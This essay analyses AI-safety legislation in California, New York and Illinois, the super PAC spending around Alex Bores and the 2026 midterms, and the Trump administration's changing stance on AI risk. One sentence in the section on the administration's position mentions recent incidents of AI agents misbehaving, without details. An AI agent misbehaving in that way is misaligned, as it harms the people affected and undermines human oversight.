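Gavin Newsom vetoed one AI safety bill and Kathy Hochul weakened another, but neither governor cited the funding of a bill's supporters as a reason. Claims that critics worked for rivals were more prominent in the 2026 elections, in which both sides spent heavily. But the Democrats gained so many seats that November that it is hard to tell how much the money or the accusations mattered.

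### The bills

Between February and August 2024, legislators dropped SB 1047's perjury provision and softened its safety standard, shutdown rule and enforcement powers in response to complaints about the text. The main claim about a supporter's interests, that Dan Hendrycks's startup would profit from the bill, came in July, and both chambers still passed the bill in August. Newsom said he vetoed it over which models it covered. The claim about Hendrycks may have made Newsom or his staff more suspicious, but they were also hearing from Google, Meta, OpenAI and investors, and no public evidence shows how much each influenced them.

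The claim that critics work for rivals is even less likely to have shaped SB 53. Nathan Calvin didn't describe OpenAI's subpoenas publicly until after Newsom had signed the bill, and David Sacks attacked Anthropic a few days after that. SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047, but Newsom's veto and the expert report he commissioned explain most of the difference. OpenAI got part of what it wanted, recognition of equivalent federal rules, by arguing for harmonization.

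New York's RAISE Act was weakened more before it became law. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing unreasonably risky models and allowed fines of up to $30 million. The final law drops that ban and caps fines at $3 million. Governor Hochul's stated reason for the changes was that the original obligations weren't specific enough. Leading the Future opposed the original bill but accepted the modified one, according to Newsday (2026).

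In November 2025, while Hochul was deciding whether to sign the bill, Leading the Future named the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, as a target. This may have worried Hochul, but trade associations were lobbying against the bill too, and Trump issued his order against state AI laws eight days before she signed. Her public explanation doesn't show which of these mattered.

Illinois, by contrast, added yearly audits through SB 315, which received only five opposing votes across both chambers. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, so opponents could hardly present it as one company's plan to hurt the other.

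The clearest case of an official using a linkage claim comes from the push to preempt state AI laws. Sacks was leading Trump's AI policy when he accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, two months before the executive order on preemption. The House had voted for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws five months before his post, so he was probably defending a policy the administration already favoured, and his accusation is unlikely to have prompted it.

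Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the White House also pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. Fiefia refused, criticized AI super PACs in his campaign and won his race for the state Senate in June.

### The fight over Alex Bores

In *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*, Bores (2026) recalls learning by phone on 16 November 2025 that an AI super PAC had named him its number-one enemy. He was running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan.

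The super PAC's advertisements attacked Bores over his former job at Palantir. One included the line "ICE is powered by Bores' tech," according to a CNN report by Wright. ICE is Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal agency that carries out deportations. Bores said he had left Palantir because of its work for the agency. He sent a cease-and-desist letter calling the claims false and defamatory, but the committee behind the advertisement didn't back down, City & State (2026) reported. Joe Lonsdale, a donor to Leading the Future, co-founded Palantir, so the network was attacking Bores for a connection that one of its own donors shared.

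Leading the Future also claimed that Bores was linked to Anthropic. Josh Vlasto, who helps lead the network, told Newsday that it had said "from day one" that Anthropic, its investors and "the dark-money groups it funds" would spend millions on Bores. (Dark money is political spending by groups that don't have to name their donors.) Other candidates repeated the charge. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, told Bores he was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic".

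Vlasto's prediction came true, partly because of what his own network did. The network had already spent $1.1 million against Bores when Public First's Democratic arm put $450,000 into supporting him in February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Chris Larsen, who has invested in Anthropic, pledged about $3.5 million and said his decision "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats" against candidates who wanted regulation.

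Bores received a great deal of help from people connected with Anthropic. But that is poor evidence that he wrote the RAISE Act for the company, because the legislature passed the act eight months before Public First's committee spent anything on his race. Brad Carson of Public First also objected that his side had raised $30 million from nonprofits before Anthropic gave it anything.

Published totals for the race are consistent on spending against Bores but differ on spending for him. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, put Leading the Future's spending against him at $8.2 million. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counted $19 million in support from all the committees that favour AI safety rules. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, attributed about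 $15 million to Public First. Subtracting Leading the Future's spending from Sledge's total of $21.3 million for the two main networks leaves about $13 million for Public First. The higher totals presumably include Larsen's committee and other allies.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher on 23 June. Bores's supporters had outspent Leading the Future by about two to one, so it is hard to credit the attacks with his defeat. Lasher was already the favourite, and Rogelberg reports that he had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York City.

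The result is also weak evidence of what voters thought of regulation. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, and he later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Carson had told Newsday before the vote, "We win either way." There seems to be no published polling on whether voters had heard the claim that Anthropic was buying the seat, or whether they cared.

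### How much the AI committees spent

Reports of AI spending on the 2026 elections range from about $50 million to $250 million, mostly because they count different things.

| Total | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | The primaries | The Leading the Future and Public First networks |
| $72.3 million | To 6 November | Direct election spending by AI-focused super PACs |
| $79 million | The whole campaign | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats |
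| More than $180 million | Before the midterms | Money from AI companies, executives and investors, for either side |
| $250 million | To 4 November | Cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together |

The first figure is Sledge's and the second is Gage's. Stan took the third from a tracker run by the writer Molly White, and the fourth is Campaign Legal Center's. The largest comes from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), published nine days later, put the cryptocurrency industry's share at $170 million. That leaves about $80 million for AI, which matches the figure in White's tracker.

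Gage attributes $27.9 million of the $72.3 million to the industry's side and $44.4 million to committees that favour regulation. Supporters of regulation spent more in this election, although Leading the Future had started with a much larger fund. These totals aren't exact. In mid-October, Hashim and Irwin put spending by Leading the Future and its affiliates at $28.4 million, slightly more than Gage's later figure for the whole industry side, so they and Gage must be counting some payments differently.

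Counts of how much money Leading the Future has left also differ. Stan put it at just over $20 million after the election, while an October count of its whole network came to $34 million. The two counts may cover different committees.

### The November results

| Committee | Result in November | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Lost all three competitive races it entered, won in safe seats | Its known spending in one of the three was in the primary, which its candidate won |
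| Public First | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost | The whole country swung the same way |
| Guardrails Alliance | All five candidates it opposed lost | Four were Republicans |
| Tomorrow Together | All six candidates it opposed lost | All six were Republicans |

Leading the Future spent the most on supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Stan puts the amount at $4.8 million and White puts it at $4.1 million, while Gage found $3.2 million in the official filings. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". The network also backed Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, and both lost.

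Public First supported Scott Wiener, who won a seat in the House. Its Republican candidates did badly, apart from Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska.

Tomorrow Together is a newer committee that favours regulation. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, leads it with Karthik Ganapathy. The committee and Guardrails Alliance have defeated a total of ten candidates, nine of them Republicans. Gage puts their combined record at 11 for 11, which counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because he is on both lists.

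Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and won control of both chambers. In a year like that, a committee that opposes vulnerable Republicans will have an excellent record even if its advertisements do nothing. If each of those nine Republicans had a 90% chance of losing anyway, and the races were independent, all nine would lose 39% of the time. The real chance would be higher, because a national swing moves many races in the same direction. Gage warns that the effects of the money and the wave are hard to separate.

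Public First is the best comparison because it supported candidates in both parties for the same reason. If its advertisements had decided the races, the Republicans it supported should have done about as well as the Democrats. The candidates' party explains the results much better than the advertisements do. The advertisements may have changed some votes in close races, but measuring this would require a comparison with similar districts that had no AI money, or polls of the same voters before and after they saw the advertisements.

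The swing to the Democrats could explain every defeat except that of Jimmy Gomez, the Los Angeles Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed. But that is only one race, and incumbents can lose for many reasons.

The industry's money was also rarely tested in competitive races. By late October only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general elections, Sledge found. Wins in safe seats can make a committee look effective, but they don't show that it is. White gives the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC, which boasted that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. In 74 of them its candidate had been a clear or likely favourite, and it won only 10 of 18 competitive races.

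Newsweek tried to connect the midterm results to AI policy by scoring every member of Congress from "AI skeptic" to "AI booster". *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans then known to have lost were boosters, but it doesn't give the share of boosters among those who kept their seats. If that share is also about 87%, boosters were no more likely to lose than other House Republicans.

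### What voters thought about AI

Americans were uneasy about AI before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In an NBC News poll that March, 57% of voters said AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and in a Gallup survey in May, seven in ten people opposed an AI data centre in their community. But AI wasn't a priority for most of them. Rogelberg reported that when Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI ranked 29th, even though it had gained more in importance than any other issue.

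Polls taken around the election gave very different figures for how much AI influenced votes, probably because the pollsters asked different questions. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Brent Buchanan of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, found that only 1% named AI as what drove their vote (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). A voter can rate AI as a major factor and still choose the cost of living when asked what mattered most.

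These polls don't show whether the events of September changed anyone's mind about regulation, because no pollster asked the same question before and after. Most of the polls weren't about regulation. Cygnal came closest, asking which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election. Respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

Voters also decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and opponents of development won 40 of them. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, told the Newsweek panel that Democratic and Republican areas voted much the same way. The results are strong evidence of opposition to data centres, but people objected because of electricity bills, water and jobs as well as distrust of AI, so someone who votes against a data centre may have no opinion on whether a developer should publish a safety framework.

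### The administration's position

Trump's statements about AI risk changed several times in the autumn. On 14 September, six days after Coxon's resignation, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Within three weeks he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. At its first meeting, the task force commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to Hashim and Irwin. It also told Emil Michael of the Pentagon to set up a way to report AI incidents.

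In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Two weeks later, according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026), he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". He had moved towards admitting that AI could be dangerous, but not towards supporting binding rules.

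Michael had called effective altruism's ideology "dangerous" in September. A month later he was working on incident reporting, which SB 53 already required and safety groups had campaigned for. Attacking the movement didn't stop the administration from borrowing one of its milder proposals. It is unclear from the statements why Trump softened, but recent incidents of AI agents misbehaving and the approaching election are plausible reasons.

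### Coverage of motives

Many news stories described the Bores race as a fight between companies. In *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center*, Nichols (2026) notes that The New York Times called it an "AI Proxy Fight" and The Wall Street Journal "a Bitter AI War". Readers who saw only those phrases could easily have missed that both leading candidates had sponsored the same safety law.

But these are examples, and nobody appears to have counted how much coverage went to motives and how much to the content of proposals. The articles Birhane and colleagues studied and the posts Tyler Johnston collected can't provide that count either. Newsday repeated the charge that Anthropic was buying the seat, but it also explained what the RAISE Act requires, so a story about motives doesn't always leave out the policy.

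### Did it backfire?

Encode's Nathan Calvin told Axios that Bores was polling in the single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of winning. Calvin is not neutral, but an NPR report said much the same before the primary. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) said the many advertisements seemed mainly to have raised Bores's profile. Some of that effect must have come from his supporters' larger spending, though many of them said they were responding to the attacks.

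Leading the Future also lost support among its donors. It reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, and a representative of the investor Ron Conway said Conway regretted giving it money. Hashim and Irwin found that, although the network set out to discourage regulation, it had spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Stan reported that even Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

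Politicians don't seem to have been scared off talking about AI, either. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI three weeks before the election and won, even though a pro-AI group had spent about $1 million supporting his opponent.

This is fairly good evidence that the super PAC's spending backfired, but much weaker evidence about the effect of claiming that critics work for rivals. Voters may have disliked the advertisements, the donors or data centres without having any view on who funds Encode. OpenAI's subpoenas brought Encode sympathetic coverage and drew criticism from inside OpenAI, but no poll shows that the subpoenas increased support for SB 53.

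The spending could also have deterred legislators in ways that election results don't show. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that super PACs are partly "sending a signal to other politicians". A legislator who saw what happened to Bores, for example, could have decided not to introduce a bill.

### Did it make safety a partisan issue?

The attacks on effective altruism may have succeeded in a different way, by persuading Republicans that AI safety is the other side's cause. The memo that Curi and Caputo obtained fits this reading, since its author wrote it with Trump in mind. Most of the Republicans Public First backed lost, which may also discourage others from taking up the issue, even if the national swing caused those losses.

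Like the industry's allies, some supporters of regulation are pushing AI safety toward becoming a Democratic issue. Tomorrow Together opposed only Republicans, and Gage says it and Guardrails Alliance want to make the Democrats the party that stands up to the AI industry.

So far, though, the evidence of a partisan split is thin. Newsweek found that the average Republican and Democrat in Congress held similar positions on AI safety and regulation. They were far apart only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 on its five-point scale and Democrats 1.97. The Illinois House passed SB 315 with no votes against, and both Fiefia and Moran are Republicans who have supported AI safety bills. Newsweek published only one set of scores, which can't show whether the parties were closer before the attacks began.

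The partisan reading may prove more accurate in the future, since Hashim and Irwin expect Leading the Future to return with a "much more partisan" plan for 2028.
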